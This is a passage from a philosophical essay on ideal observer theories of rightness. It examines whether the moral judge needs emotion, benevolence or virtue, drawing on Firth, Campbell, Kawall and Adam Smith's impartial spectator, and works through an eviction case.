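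Even a judge who only tracks rightness might need emotions. Robert Cowan's *C.D. Broad on Moral Sense Theories in Ethics* discusses philosophers who treat emotions as a kind of perception. On their view, fear presents a thing as dangerous, and disapproval can present an act as wrong. Cowan borrows Harman's example of hoodlums setting fire to a cat. A witness without emotions could see what the hoodlums do and hear the cat, but on this view she would lack the experience through which other people perceive that the act is wrong. Cowan does not endorse the view, and Price would say that the witness could still work out by reason that the act is wrong.

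An unfeeling judge could also report how other people feel. Broad (1946) pointed out that someone who is indifferent to jazz, or dislikes it, can truly say that it is popular. Similarly, a judge without emotions could learn which acts warm-hearted people approve of and predict their reactions perfectly. But then their reactions, rather than hers, would determine what is right, so she would not be the ideal observer.

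### Why an impartial judge would care

Harman explains why a response-dependent theory cannot dispense with the observer's feelings by assuming that he approves of acts simply because they are right. On such a theory, an act is right because impartial spectators would favour it. If they favoured it because it was right, they would be favouring it because they would favour it, which Harman calls perverse. They must therefore have some other reason to favour it.

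When the observer learns that a tenant facing eviction would lose the rooms his child lived in, that loss must count against the eviction before anyone has called the eviction wrong. Self-interest makes some facts count in this way for most people, but it cannot influence a disinterested observer. Harman remarks that twentieth-century discussions of ideal observers tended to neglect why an impartial spectator would care about anything. The traditional answer is benevolence, though a theorist could choose some other concern.

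The premise about emotion and concern is plausible because it would be false only if a reaction could favour or oppose an act without involving either.

### The narrow reading and moral emotion

Firth can easily answer this objection, because his definition forbids only emotions aimed at particular individuals as such. It allows a judge to be indignant whenever a landlord cheats a grieving tenant, and that indignation gives her a verdict on each such landlord.

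Broad adopts a similar restriction for a similar purpose. He considers the view that an act is right if any normal person in a normal state would feel a pro-emotion towards it. He suggests that a normal state excludes anger at the agent, jealousy of him and fear of him, because these feelings can suppress or reverse moral emotion. On this view, we calm a judge down so that her moral emotions can work properly.

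Broad also distinguishes two ways of feeling an emotion. It is mediated if we feel it because of a characteristic we believe its object has, and unmediated if we feel it "for no assignable reason". Anger at someone for lying is mediated, while a dislike we cannot explain is unmediated. Broad observes that people who start with an unmediated dislike tend to go on to attribute faults to its object that would justify it. This may be what happened to the judge in the reservoir case, who could not stand the engineer and found everything he proposed arrogant. The distinction cannot fully replace Firth's definition, since she could dislike the engineer because of his voice, and that dislike would be mediated. But it explains how a judge can be indignant and still be responding to the case.

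Emotions can also help a judge weigh considerations. Suppose a nurse tells a patient's wife the truth about his illness. She is honest and does more good than she could in any other way, but she breaks a confidence. On the theory Broad is examining, a judge tends to feel a pro-emotion of some strength towards the honesty and the benefit and an anti-emotion towards the breach, and these combine into the judge's feeling about the whole act. A judge with no emotions would need some other way to combine these considerations.

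Giubilini and Savulescu report that Brandt took the ethically significant reaction to include a feeling of approval. This suggests a solution that even defenders of the wide reading might accept, which is to forbid every emotion except approval and disapproval. We want to keep emotions out of a verdict because they distort it, but approval and disapproval can hardly distort the verdict if they constitute it.

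But it is not obvious what an observer like this would approve of. Broad regards it as purely contingent that human beings have moral emotions at all, and that they feel the favourable kind towards promise-keeping rather than promise-breaking. He compares this to our liking sugar and disliking castor oil. People who disapprove of cruelty usually also pity the victim. A theorist who removes the pity and keeps the disapproval has to explain why the observer would still disapprove of cruelty rather than of something else.

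He also has to distinguish moral disapproval from other kinds of aversion. Broad thought that people often mistake a "quasi-moral" repugnance, such as their feelings about unusual sexual desires, for real moral disapproval. If an observer could feel only one kind of aversion, it would have to be moral disapproval.

### Experiencing an act as required

Firth suggested that the reaction might be an experience of an act as required, or of what the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler called requiredness, and did not insist that it be an emotion. When a tune breaks off one note before the end, the missing note seems required, and a listener can hear this without being upset. A bystander who sees a child slip under the water may similarly experience going in after her as required. If an observer could have this experience without emotion, he would still reach verdicts, and the relevant reactions would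 not have to be favourable or unfavourable attitudes.

If the bystander experiences a pull towards the water, that is hard to distinguish from a desire to save the child. An observer who felt such a pull would have concern, so he would not be a counterexample.

Alternatively, the experience could be purely intellectual, like the way it seems to most people that nothing can be red and green all over. Cowan points out that without stipulating that moral experience is a feeling, moral sense theories would be hard to tell apart from rational intuitionism, the view that reason produces such experiences. An intellectual experience would suit a dispassionate judge, but it would fit badly into a theory on which the judge's reactions constitute rightness. We can say what it is for a tomato to look red by pointing to a visual sensation. An intellectual experience has no such sensation, so we would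 have to describe it as the experience in which an act seems to be required, and being required is what the theory was meant to explain.

A felt demand that is neither a desire nor a thought may be a third possibility. But something must still explain why the observer feels it in response to drowning children and feels it less, or not at all, in response to crooked pictures.

### Calm desires

A better way to do without emotion is to give the observer desires. Hume noticed that some desires, such as kindness to children, can govern what people do while hardly disturbing the mind. A father may make his daughter's lunch every morning for ten years because he wants her to eat well, yet feel nothing in particular on most of those mornings. A judge could have a similarly steady desire for people to keep their homes. She would oppose the eviction to the extent that it conflicted with what she wanted.

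Campbell counts desires among the reactions that can give things moral value, so his theory has room for such a judge. Giubilini and Savulescu provide some further support. They accept that emotions are fundamental to how people make moral judgments, but argue that what matters is the function certain emotions perform, which something else might perform better. If compassion serves to make a judge give weight to other people's suffering, a calm desire that others not suffer might do the same without making her cry.

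Hume would not have called this judge passionless, because he classified calm desires as passions. His usage would make the wide reading much more demanding, since an observer free of every passion would want nothing. But most people would describe the father at the kitchen counter as unemotional without suggesting that he doesn't care about his daughter. A judge can lack emotion in this ordinary sense and still reach verdicts.

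A more serious worry is that calm desires may depend on a disposition to feel stronger emotions. The father would presumably be frightened if his daughter disappeared, and we might doubt that he cared about her if he wasn't. This is good evidence about human fathers, but it does not show that every possible judge who wants people to do well must be disposed to feel fear or grief when they don't.

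### Harrison's ideal reactions and Rankin's passionate judge

Jonathan Harrison's *Some Comments on Professor Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (1956) is an early source for the objection that Firth neglects the part emotions play in morality, since none of his observer's six traits is an emotion. Giubilini and Savulescu, who cite the paper for this objection, reply that the observer also has to react, and that his reaction may well involve a feeling. The objection is therefore strong against a theory that leaves the observer no way to react, but weaker against Firth's.

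Harrison also suggested that we idealize reactions instead of observers, a proposal now known as Ideal Moral Reaction Theory. It is attractive because an ordinary person might have an ideal reaction. A magistrate who judges her own family badly could still react to a stranger's eviction exactly as she should. We might call her reaction ideal if no further fact, however vividly she imagined it, would change it. She would not have to hold every life in her mind at once, so the doubts of Sobel, Rosati and Velleman would seem less pressing.

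But it is hard to do without the observer. To show that no further facts would change the magistrate's reaction, we have to ask how she would react as she learned more and more of them, and eventually we are asking about someone very like Firth's observer. Testing one fact at a time would avoid this, but it could miss facts that change her mind only in combination. She might think it fair to evict the tenant if she learned only that he had lost his job, or only that the landlord had caused a firm to close, but not once she learned both and saw that the landlord was responsible for the job loss.

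The change does not answer the reaction argument either, because Harrison still required the being who has the ideal reaction to be dispassionate. If "dispassionate" means having neither emotion nor concern, such a being would not react to anything, so there would be no ideal reactions.

Rankin's passionate judge avoids this problem. Rankin also argues that passion provides a motive for action, but it is unclear whose motive this would be, because the judge does not have to act. The landlord decides about the eviction, and an imaginary judge's compassion does not make her compassionate. Harman thinks that, in any case, winning a spectator's approval would be the wrong motive if it were her only reason for sparing the tenant. But he also says that a theory of this kind has to explain why decent people are moved to do what spectators would favour, and that this cannot be a coincidence. A passionate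 judge helps to explain it if the feelings that move decent people also produce the judge's reactions.

Rankin's other reason for giving the judge passion is that it keeps ethical decisions within human grasp. This makes the judge easier to consult, but it would not show that her verdicts were better.

### Which kinds of dispassion survive

A judge with neither emotions nor concerns cannot be Firth's ideal observer, because Firth defines rightness by the observer's reactions and this judge would have none. He could still identify what is right, but only if rightness doesn't depend on his reactions and reason alone can detect it. A judge who has concerns but cannot imagine how emotions feel also fails to qualify, because he isn't omnipercipient.

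Two kinds of dispassionate judge remain. One is dispassionate only in the narrow sense, so she can feel pity, indignation and many other emotions. The knowledge argument does not rule her out as long as she can imagine the brother's rage without sharing it, and the reaction argument does not apply to her.

The second judge is dispassionate on the wide reading but has calm desires. She has felt grief in the past, or can imagine it without having felt it, but she feels no emotion about the case in front of her. She also satisfies both arguments. But her desires need a source, and Firth's appeal to ordinary human concern may not provide one without the emotions that usually come with that concern. A theorist who wants this judge therefore has to add a concern to the list of her traits and say what it is a concern for.

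## Whether benevolence or virtue may be written into the judge

Benevolence is the obvious concern to add. Firth left it off his list, but philosophers had connected it with a moral spectator more than two centuries earlier.

### From Hutcheson to the benevolent observer

Francis Hutcheson, who taught Adam Smith at Glasgow, put benevolence at the centre of morality in 1725. He thought people have a moral sense, which makes them take pleasure in actions done out of love, gratitude or compassion, even in a distant country or a past age. He insisted that benevolence is disinterested. A merchant who feeds a starving town no longer seems benevolent once we learn he did it to win a contract.

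In 1728 Hutcheson used a spectator to define moral obligation. He wrote that a person is morally obliged to do something if every spectator who fully considered the circumstances would approve of his doing it and disapprove of his not doing it. Campbell reads this as the origin of the benevolent ideal observer, although Hutcheson never used such a phrase and said little about how to idealize a spectator. On this reading, the spectator needs a moral sense, which consists of esteem and benevolence, both kinds of love.

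The reading is open to doubt, because a spectator could approve of every kind act he saw without wanting anyone to be happy. But Hutcheson also described benevolence as a determination towards universal happiness, and he held that the best action is the one that produces the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers. A spectator who wants everyone to be happy would at least suit his theory.

In the twentieth century, philosophers began to discuss the benevolent observer as if someone had already defended the idea. Hare credited it to Firth. Brandt knew that Firth's list did not include benevolence, and in 1979 he described a second version of the theory that adds it. In a footnote he named Hume, Smith, Broad, Harrison, William Kneale and himself as occasional supporters of something like this version. Campbell checked the names and found that none had defended the addition in print. Kneale's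 one substantial article on ethics does not contain the word "benevolence".

### Two judges who know everything

There was a good reason to want the addition, though. Richard Henson objected in 1956 that he could not see why Firth's observer should approve of people being happy rather than unhappy. Campbell develops the objection using the example of sadists and psychopaths, who might have all the knowledge and impartiality Firth requires.

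Suppose a malicious judge of the eviction knows every non-moral fact, can picture the tenant's grief perfectly, and wants people to suffer, for no further reason. She is disinterested because she doesn't mind who suffers. She hates nobody in particular, so she is dispassionate on the narrow reading, and if her desire is calm, she may be dispassionate on the wide reading too. She is also perfectly consistent in favouring whichever decision will cause more misery, and her knowledge makes her better at identifying that decision.

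An indifferent judge knows and pictures just as much but doesn't care how anyone fares. If she cares about nothing else either, she reaches no verdict. If she cares about something else, such as the number of blades of grass in Mongolia, she reaches verdicts, but the tenant's suffering has no bearing on them.

Firth can exclude the sadist and the psychopath as judges only by saying that they are not normal human beings. Campbell replies that what is normal can change. If an accident killed everyone except the sadists and psychopaths, malice or indifference would become normal. Firth could avoid this by defining "normal" as what is normal among human beings as they actually are today. What is right would then stay the same after the accident, but it would still depend on how human beings happened to turn out. David Lewis, who accepted a similar theory of value, was uneasy about the same dependence.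 He wrote that we might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze", and that we would then have spoken truly in calling them values.

Campbell also asks why anyone would want the judge to be normal. Presumably ordinary people have some trait that sadists and psychopaths lack, and a theorist who knows what it is can require it of the judge directly. Campbell thinks the trait is concern for welfare.

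### Campbell's benevolent observer

Campbell's observer is informed, rational and benevolent. Campbell calls him minimal because he has no more psychology than these traits require. Being rational means drawing the conclusions that follow from what he knows and wanting each means in proportion to how well it would serve his ends.

Campbell defines benevolence as an impartial final care for the welfare of conscious creatures. A care is final if a person has it for the sake of its object and not as a way of getting something else. A racing driver who cares about speed only because he wants to win doesn't have a final care for speed. The observer's care is impartial in that he never gives anyone's welfare extra weight just because it is that particular person's. He can still prefer to help a tenant over a landlord if the tenant would gain more.

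All of a minimal observer's wishes, hopes and fears come from his benevolence, so Campbell can let all of them count towards what is morally valuable. An observer who wasn't minimal might also have wishes that have nothing to do with welfare. He might want everyone to raise their left arm at 4.23 on a Tuesday afternoon, and raising it would then be morally valuable.

This benevolence differs from sympathy in that it doesn't require imagining another person's experiences. Campbell likes beetroot chips, and a friend who loathes them sometimes buys them for him. The friend doesn't imagine enjoying them, and perhaps couldn't, but he cares about Campbell and knows that Campbell enjoys them. Similarly, the observer needs to know how much an experience adds to or takes from someone's welfare, but need not imagine having it. Campbell therefore drops the requirement of omnipercipience, which avoids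 the doubts that Sobel, Rosati and Velleman raised about holding many lives in one mind. He has to assume that facts about welfare are available to someone who hasn't had the experiences. As a physicalist, he expects that a completed neuroscience could supply these facts.

Campbell's benevolence is also different from being emotional. A judge with strong feelings might be envious, squeamish or homesick, and minimality excludes all of these unless caring about welfare requires them. Campbell does not decide whether benevolence requires any emotion. He considers defining it more simply, as an impartial *desire* for welfare. On that definition, his observer could be the judge with only calm desires from the previous section.

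Campbell leans towards a richer kind of care, partly because of an example from the philosopher Christian Coons. A civil servant at a department of human welfare becomes so invested in his work that he values welfare for its own sake, but he cares for nobody and thinks nobody deserves care. Coons says this man misses the point of promoting welfare. Campbell answers that an observer who really cares is open to regret, love and shame, and must at some time have imagined what other people's experiences are like. This makes the observer warmer than the civil servant, but it does not fully meet Coons's complaint, because the observer still ultimately cares about welfare and not the people who have it.

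### What follows if only welfare matters

On Campbell's theory, only welfare is valuable in its own right, because it is the only thing the observer cares about for its own sake. This view is called welfarism. Freedom, honesty and knowledge matter only for their effect on someone's welfare.

Campbell supports welfarism with two imagined cases, each of which varies one supposed value while keeping another fixed. In the first, everyone has a certain amount of freedom and suffers as much as possible, and a switch would end the suffering without changing anyone's freedom. Campbell thinks there is some moral pressure to flip it. In the second, a switch would make everyone freer without making anyone's life go better, and Campbell feels no pressure to flip it. He suspects that people who do feel it have come to value freedom for its own sake because it so often improves lives. But he admits that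 he has no further argument to offer a pluralist, someone who believes in several basic values, who considers both cases carefully and still disagrees.

Campbell also accepts what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument concerns a series of worlds, beginning with one where everyone has an excellent life. Each later world has a larger population whose lives are slightly less good but contain more welfare in total, and the last has an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If more total welfare is always better, the last world is the best. Campbell finds each step convincing, because a very small fall in average welfare seems worth accepting for many additional people who are almost as happy. If each world is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

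Most people recoil from this conclusion, and Campbell uses Michael Huemer's work to explain why they might be mistaken. They may be asking which world they would prefer to live in, which ignores how many others live there. They are also bad at adding up a small amount many times. Few people would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick. And when they picture a life that is just worth living, they may imagine being bored by it, and so picture a life worse than the one intended.

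These explanations give us some reason to distrust the recoil, but they don't show that a benevolent judge would rank worlds by total welfare. Impartial care does not by itself determine how the judge should combine different people's welfare. A judge who gave extra weight to whoever was worst off could be equally impartial, since she would give it to anyone in that position.

Coons's own judge, the ideal carer, cares about individuals for their own sakes and avoids the conclusion in another way. Moving from the first world to the second would either replace the people who already exist or make them worse off, and nobody who cared about them would want that. Campbell replies with a case in which a million people are living happily and a switch would create a hundred million more, equally happy and completely isolated from the first million. The ideal carer is indifferent to the switch, since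 flipping it would do nothing for anyone who already exists. Campbell thinks this indifference is absurd. Both judges are benevolent in the everyday sense, so a theorist who adds benevolence to the list still has to choose between them, and the choice affects which worlds count as better.

### The circularity objection

Suppose a theorist says that the judge is benevolent because benevolence is morally good. The judge's reactions were supposed to explain the goodness of benevolence, among other things, but the theorist has now used that goodness to explain the reactions. The theory is therefore either circular or leaves the goodness of benevolence unexplained.

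Harrison gave a version of this objection in 1971, in a passage Campbell quotes at length. He asked why an ideal observer should be dispassionate or consistent, and suspected that we choose these traits because we approve of them and think it wrong to lack them. If so, we already claim to know some of what the observer was going to tell us. Harrison compared this to "rigging the election", because we would keep redefining the observer until he approved of what we approve of.

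Firth was right in one respect when he said that giving the observer love and compassion would not be a logical mistake. Campbell defines benevolence in terms of care, welfare and impartiality, without mentioning goodness, so his theory is no more circular in its wording than Firth's.

Campbell started from his own moral convictions, but he defends this with a distinction he takes from Bruce Brower. A response-dependent theory would fail if the facts about value were settled independently of anyone's responses, but not merely because its author used beliefs about value as a guide.

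But David Enoch, a critic of these theories, wants a reason for idealizing the judge in a particular way, beyond its giving the verdicts we expected. Knowledge and impartiality seem to meet this demand. We want them in a football referee or a historian too, and we can want them before we know what the verdict will be. But once we make the judge benevolent, we already know that suffering will count against an act. Harrison's complaint about a rigged election is therefore stronger against benevolence than against the traits he mentions.

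Campbell's main reply is that he is proposing a concept of moral value for people to adopt, not describing the moral concepts they already have. He thinks a proposal may be judged by how well it works and how much it preserves of what we care about. Enoch agrees that his own objection does not apply to revisionary theories like this. Our existing convictions still limit what Campbell can propose. An observer who cared only about destroying red barns in Ohio would be useless, because that is not what morality is about. At the other extreme, an observer designed to share all our moral reactions would be ad hoc. Campbell uses ordinary convictions to settle roughly what morality is about, then lets the observer overrule many of them.

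This reply answers the charge of circularity, but it means that appealing to the observer adds little to an argument. Campbell concedes that his theory makes "no argumentative progress" over welfarism defended without an observer. If the landlord doubts that welfare is all that matters, she will not be persuaded because a judge defined as caring only about welfare disagrees with her.

The malicious judge shows the same limitation. Campbell thinks it an advantage of his theory that welfare is valuable in every possible world. He contrasts this with a theory on which things are cool because young people in Brooklyn call them cool, so portable record players could easily stop being cool if those people changed their minds. An observer who stopped caring about welfare would no longer be benevolent, so Lewis's worry about seasickness doesn't arise. But someone could also define an observer with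 an impartial final care for misery, and on that theory misery would be valuable in every possible world. In both cases the necessity comes from the definition, so it gives us no reason to choose the benevolent judge.

Campbell would say that a theorist of misery had changed the subject. He imagines someone who insists that welfare is bad, and proposes to let that person talk about "schmorality" while the rest of us talk about morality. This seems a fair reply to someone who uses the word "morality" oddly. It is less satisfying as a reply to the malicious judge, who seems to have something badly wrong with her beyond talking about a different subject. Campbell can say that her desires are bad, because a benevolent observer would want her not to have them, but he can't say that she has overlooked a fact or reasoned poorly.

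### Kawall's virtuous observer

Benevolence is only one of the traits we admire, and a theorist could give the judge all of them. In *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, Kawall (2002) proposed that an act is right if and only if an unimpaired, fully informed and virtuous observer would deem it right.

Kawall was trying to improve on the formula from virtue ethics that an act is right if a virtuous person would do it in the circumstances. Virtuous people sometimes act badly because they don't know enough, as Oedipus did when he married his mother. They can also be incapacitated, and a saint drugged with a hallucinogen might throw a child from a tall building to help her fly. An addict with a high tolerance for the same drug might rescue a child from a fire when no drugged saint could, but the formula would not count the rescue as right. Kawall avoids these results by asking for the judgment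 of a virtuous person who knows the facts and watches from outside.

Kawall's observer has a much richer emotional life than Campbell's needs. Virtues include concerns and emotional dispositions, so the observer cannot be what Kawall calls a mere centre of computation. A compassionate person dwells on another's condition and feels something about it, and an honest person tends to look favourably on truthful people.

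Kawall anticipates the question of how this observer decides. If she asks what a virtuous observer would say, she is consulting herself. If she has nothing to consult, she has no guidance. If she applies a moral principle such as "maximize happiness", the principle determines her judgment and her virtue is irrelevant. Kawall answers that virtues already contain the concerns she needs. A grateful person, for example, cares about her benefactors without needing a theory that requires it. A benevolent judge can give the same kind of answer, but with one concern instead of several.

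Whether the judge may be defined as virtuous depends on whether we can first say what the virtues are. If a virtue is a trait that leads people to act rightly, we can't identify one until we know which acts are right, which is what the theory is supposed to tell us. If a virtue is whatever an ideal observer would approve of, we need to know what she would approve of before we can describe her as virtuous. Campbell avoids this difficulty because he can define benevolence without saying that it is a virtue. Kawall acknowledges in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that a virtuous observer requires an independent account of the virtues.

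He had already sketched one in his doctoral dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001). It has two stages. We first ask which traits psychologically healthy human beings consider ideal, and we imagine semi-ideal observers who have those traits. We then ask which traits the semi-ideal observers consider ideal, and fully ideal observers have those.

What people consider ideal is a psychological fact, so this procedure can identify the virtues without assuming what is right. But it still relies on the idea of psychological health. If a sadist counts as unhealthy only because cruelty is wrong, the reasoning is circular again. If health only means functioning well and not being distressed, some cruel people may be healthy, and we have to hope that most others don't share their ideals. Kawall's observers also depend on what human beings are like, which he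 considers a merit because it gives us a reason to care about their judgments. Lewis's worry would apply to them, though it doesn't apply to Campbell's observer.

### Desert, loyalty and anger

A judge with several virtues may also notice things that impartial care for welfare leaves out, such as desert. Suppose the surveyor who cheated the families out of their land has retired abroad, and nobody will ever find out what he did. A pleasant holiday could go to him or to one of the people he cheated, and both would enjoy it equally. On Campbell's theory the observer has no preference, but most people would think it better if the victim got the holiday. Campbell could say our preference is a habit, formed because rewarding honest people usually makes lives go better. He says the same about freedom, and anyone who still has the preference after hearing this explanation reaches the same stalemate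 with him.

Elizabeth Anderson gives a harder example, in which the wrongdoer herself accepts the claim about what she deserves. A journalist has published a story she knew to be false, as a favour to an official. Anderson thinks it makes no sense for the journalist to seek her own advancement until she has made amends, because the journalist regards that advancement as undeserved. Campbell's observer could want her to make amends if that would help the people she misled. But he would count her promotion as a gain like anybody else's, and he would not see her scruple about it as a response to anything valuable in itself.

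Campbell's observer loves no child more than another, but he wants parents to love their own children most, because children do better that way. The observer can also have different desires about kinds of action, traits of character and particular occasions. Campbell imagines having promised to tell a friend if the friend became overweight. Telling the truth would make the friend depressed and heavier, lying would make him happy and help him lose weight, and saying nothing would be kindest. The observer may want people in general to keep their promises, want Campbell to be a kind man, and want him to lie on this occasion. Campbell holds that there is no further fact about which of these desires to follow.

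This gives loyalty a place in the theory, though an insecure one. If a father can save either his own child or two strangers, the observer may be glad that he is the kind of father who would save his child, and still want him to save the strangers on this occasion. Campbell wants to replace talk of duty with comparisons of value, so he wouldn't say that the father was obliged to do either. Kawall keeps the idea of duty, and in *Virtue theory, ideal observers, and the supererogatory* (2008) he uses the attitudes of virtuous observers to explain acts that go beyond it. He also sees no reason why a sensitive, virtuous observer would dismiss people's friendships and commitments.

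Anger is the most difficult of the three for a benevolent and minimal judge like Campbell's. He may be distressed when a landlord cheats a grieving tenant, and perhaps angry as well, since the tenant is worse off. But he cannot want the landlord's suffering for its own sake, because the landlord's welfare matters to him too. If a son breaks a promise to his dying mother and nobody is worse off, the judge has nothing to be angry about, because minimality removes every feeling that doesn't come from caring about welfare. Firth's observer could be indignant with the son if normal people would be.

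Brandt's second version adds benevolence to Firth's list but still requires the observer to be normal, so it would restore the indignation. It would also bring back some of the feelings that made normality a poor safeguard, such as contempt for people in debt, although benevolence might soften them. Kawall's observer can be angry if a virtue such as justice includes anger at the right things. But healthy people in many societies have admired men who avenge every insult, so an account of the virtues has to distinguish a just person's anger from a vengeful person's before we can use it to work out what this observer would feel.

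## How Adam Smith's impartial spectator judges by sympathy

Adam Smith considered anger just, rather than vengeful, if an impartial spectator, an informed bystander with nothing at stake, could share it as strongly as the angry person does. He judged grief, joy, gratitude and every other feeling in the same way, and he judged actions by the feelings that lead to them. The spectator can judge without a list of virtues, as long as he can feel something of what other people feel.

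### From another person's situation to approval

We cannot feel anyone else's sensations, even those of a brother on the rack. We can only imagine being on the rack ourselves, using only what we have felt before. Smith thought that imagining this is still enough to make us feel something. People who watch a dancer on a slack rope twist and balance their own bodies, and we draw back our own leg when we see a blow about to land on someone else's.

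Another person's situation moves us more than the visible signs of his feeling. If we hear a man wailing and don't know why, we are uneasy and curious, but we feel little sympathy until he tells us what has happened. Smith admitted that a smiling face seems to cheer us up at once, but he thought it does so because it suggests that something good has happened to the person.

The feeling we get in this way is weaker than the original, because we imagine ourselves in the sufferer's place only for a moment and keep remembering that we are not really in trouble. Remembering this also changes the feeling's character, so compassion is never quite the same as the sufferer's sorrow.

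We then compare our feeling with the other person's. If the two match, we approve of his feeling as suited to its cause, a fit Smith calls propriety. If he feels much more or much less than we do, we disapprove. We think a friend weak if he mourns loudly over a small loss, and we are annoyed if he laughs at a joke for longer than we can. For Smith, noticing that we entirely share a feeling is the same as approving of it, with no inference in between, just as adopting someone's opinion is approving of it.

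The comparison with opinions is imperfect. Anyone who adopts an opinion thinks it true, but two colleagues can work each other up about a third while both know their shared feeling is unjustified. Smith could reply that they know this because they have some idea how a person outside the quarrel would feel. This is a good reply, but it means that agreement with just anybody is not enough to justify a feeling, so much depends on who the spectator is.

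Hume raised a different difficulty, which Sayre-McCord explains in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*. If approval is always pleasant and consists in sympathy, then sympathizing with a grieving widow should be pleasant, but it plainly isn't. According to AdamSmithWorks' *The Psychological and Normative Framework of TMS* (2020), Smith replied in a footnote to his second edition by separating two feelings. The spectator shares the widow's grief, which hurts, but he also notices that his feeling matches hers, which is agreeable. Approval is only the second feeling.

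The person who had the original feeling also adjusts it. He badly wants others to feel as he does, but he finds that they can't feel it as strongly. So he imagines how his trouble looks to them, and taking their calmer view calms him. Smith insisted that this calm is real. A friend's company calms us, an acquaintance's calms us more, and a room full of strangers calms us most, because we expect the least sympathy from them. The sufferer and his audience still don't feel exactly alike. In Smith's musical comparison, their feelings "will never be unisons", but they may be concords, which is all that society needs.

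### The tenant's anger

We can follow these steps through the eviction by putting numbers on the feelings. Smith gives no scale, so the numbers are invented.

Suppose the landlord gives the tenant a month to leave, and the tenant's anger at her is 9 out of 10. The spectator knows about the child's death, the arrears and the landlord's debt. He imagines finding the notice on the mat of the rooms where his own child had lived, and he becomes angry too, but his anger reaches only 6 because he can't forget for long that this is not happening to him.

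The spectator also imagines the situation of the woman the tenant is angry with. He pictures opening the bank's letters and dreads losing the building. He shares the tenant's wish that she suffer for what she has done, but he also shares her fear of suffering, so his anger falls to 4. Smith thought our sympathy is divided in something like this way whenever one person is angry with another, so anger has to come down further than almost any other feeling before a bystander can share it.

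The tenant's anger is at 9 and the spectator's is at 4, so the spectator thinks that the tenant has reason to be angry but is too angry. If the tenant considers how the matter looks from outside and calms down to 4, the spectator fully sympathizes with him and so approves. If the tenant's anger sank to 1 and he apologized to the landlord for being a nuisance, the spectator would disapprove again. Smith observed that a person who submits tamely to insults provokes us as much as the person who insults him.

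The spectator treats the tenant's grief for his child differently. If the grief has an intensity of 10, the spectator might feel it at 7. Nobody has an opposing interest, so nothing reduces it further.

Part of the gap between the tenant's anger and the spectator's, from 9 to 6, exists only because the spectator is not the tenant, and has nothing to do with the landlord. In the grief case, the whole gap exists for this reason. It seems unfair to say that a father grieves too much for his child merely because a stranger, however attentive, cannot grieve as much.

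Smith softens the verdict by observing that we use two standards in very hard cases: complete propriety, which nobody in such a situation has ever reached, and the level that most people manage. A father who brings his grief down to 8 falls short of the first standard but does better than most, and may even deserve applause.

This makes the spectator kinder, but it doesn't explain why the stranger's 7 is the right amount of grief and the father's 10 is not. The nearest thing to an explanation is that people who have suffered and people who haven't become intolerable to one another if their feelings are too far apart, and can comfort one another if each side moves towards the other. That gives the father a reason to calm down in company, but a much weaker reason to think his grief is out of proportion to its cause.

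### Being in his place and being him

A spectator who puts himself in the tenant's place could imagine that he himself, with his own temperament, had lost a child and received the notice, or he could imagine being the tenant, with the tenant's temperament and memories. Early in the book, Smith's spectator mostly keeps his own character. Near the end, in a passage Sayre-McCord quotes, Smith describes sympathizing with a father who has lost his only son. He imagines being the father ("I change persons and characters") rather than asking what he himself would suffer if he had a son who died.

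This makes a large difference to the verdict. If the tenant has always been quick to take offence, a spectator who keeps his own temper gets as far as 6, but one who also imagines having the tenant's temper will come much closer to 9. The more completely he imagines being the tenant, the less he can find wrong with the tenant's anger. If he did the same for everyone, he would hardly ever disapprove of a feeling. A spectator who keeps his own character entirely has the opposite fault. If he has never wanted children, he may feel very little when he imagines losing one.

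So the spectator has to take on the tenant's love for the child but not his temper. Smith gives no rule for deciding which of a person's traits to take on. Someone who already knew which traits made the tenant's anger excessive would not need a spectator to judge whether it was excessive.

Ben-Moshe treats the two kinds of imagining as stages. Our self-love makes it hard to see things as another person does, so we can fully imagine being someone else only once we have learned to take an impartial view. He thinks this is why Smith discusses imagining being someone else only after presenting the impartial spectator. On this reading, the spectator understands each party from the inside and then compares them. This makes him better informed, but he still needs some standard of his own to find anyone's anger too strong.

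Some of Smith's examples show that the spectator isn't always trying to reproduce what the other person feels. A man who has lost his reason laughs and sings, unaware that anything is wrong. We feel anguish for him because we imagine being reduced to his condition while still able to judge it with our present reason, which Smith concedes is perhaps impossible. A sick infant feels only its present discomfort, but its mother adds her own knowledge of its helplessness and her terror of what may follow. We even pity the dead for lying in a cold grave while their friends forget them, though they feel none of this, because we imagine our own living minds inside their bodies.

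The spectator responds to the madman's situation, using abilities that the madman has lost. This sympathy isn't contagion, or the madman's singing would cheer us up. AdamSmithWorks uses these examples to contrast Smith with Hume, who thought we catch other people's emotions more or less directly. Sympathy isn't a way of detecting emotions either, since our anguish would then be a mistake, because the madman is happy and has no anguish for us to detect.

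Because the spectator imagines himself in another person's situation, he can respond to harms that the person doesn't feel. If a tenant is so numb with grief that he shrugs at an eviction notice, a judge who only registered people's feelings would find nothing to consider in the tenant's favor. The spectator is alarmed for him, because he imagines facing homelessness in a month with a clear mind. In the same way, he can resent a murder on behalf of the victim, who can no longer feel resentment.

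But the same ability can mislead him. Smith described our feeling for the dead as an illusion, because none of the things we pity them for can affect their happiness. The spectator feels what the other person doesn't in both cases, so he needs some other way to tell that he is right to be alarmed for the numb tenant and wrong to pity the dead. A judge like Campbell's, who cares directly about welfare, would at least ask what the tenant and the dead each have to lose. Smith also assumed that an infant's own discomfort can never be great, which is far from obvious. The mother's sympathy would not correct that assumption, because by his account it consists largely of her own fears.

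### Merit and demerit

Propriety concerns how a feeling relates to its cause. Smith thought we also judge the feeling behind an action by what it aims at or tends to bring about, and that this determines the action's merit or demerit, meaning whether it deserves reward or punishment. He complained that the philosophers of his time had considered little besides these aims and effects.

The spectator judges merit by sympathy, not by adding up consequences. Sayre-McCord explains that the spectator puts himself in the place of the people the action affects and finds out whether he would feel grateful or resentful. He also considers the agent's motive, because how fully he shares their gratitude or resentment depends on whether the agent acted properly. Merit therefore combines sympathy with the agent's motive and sympathy with the gratitude of those she helps, while demerit combines a failure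 to share her motive with sympathy for the resentment of those she harms.

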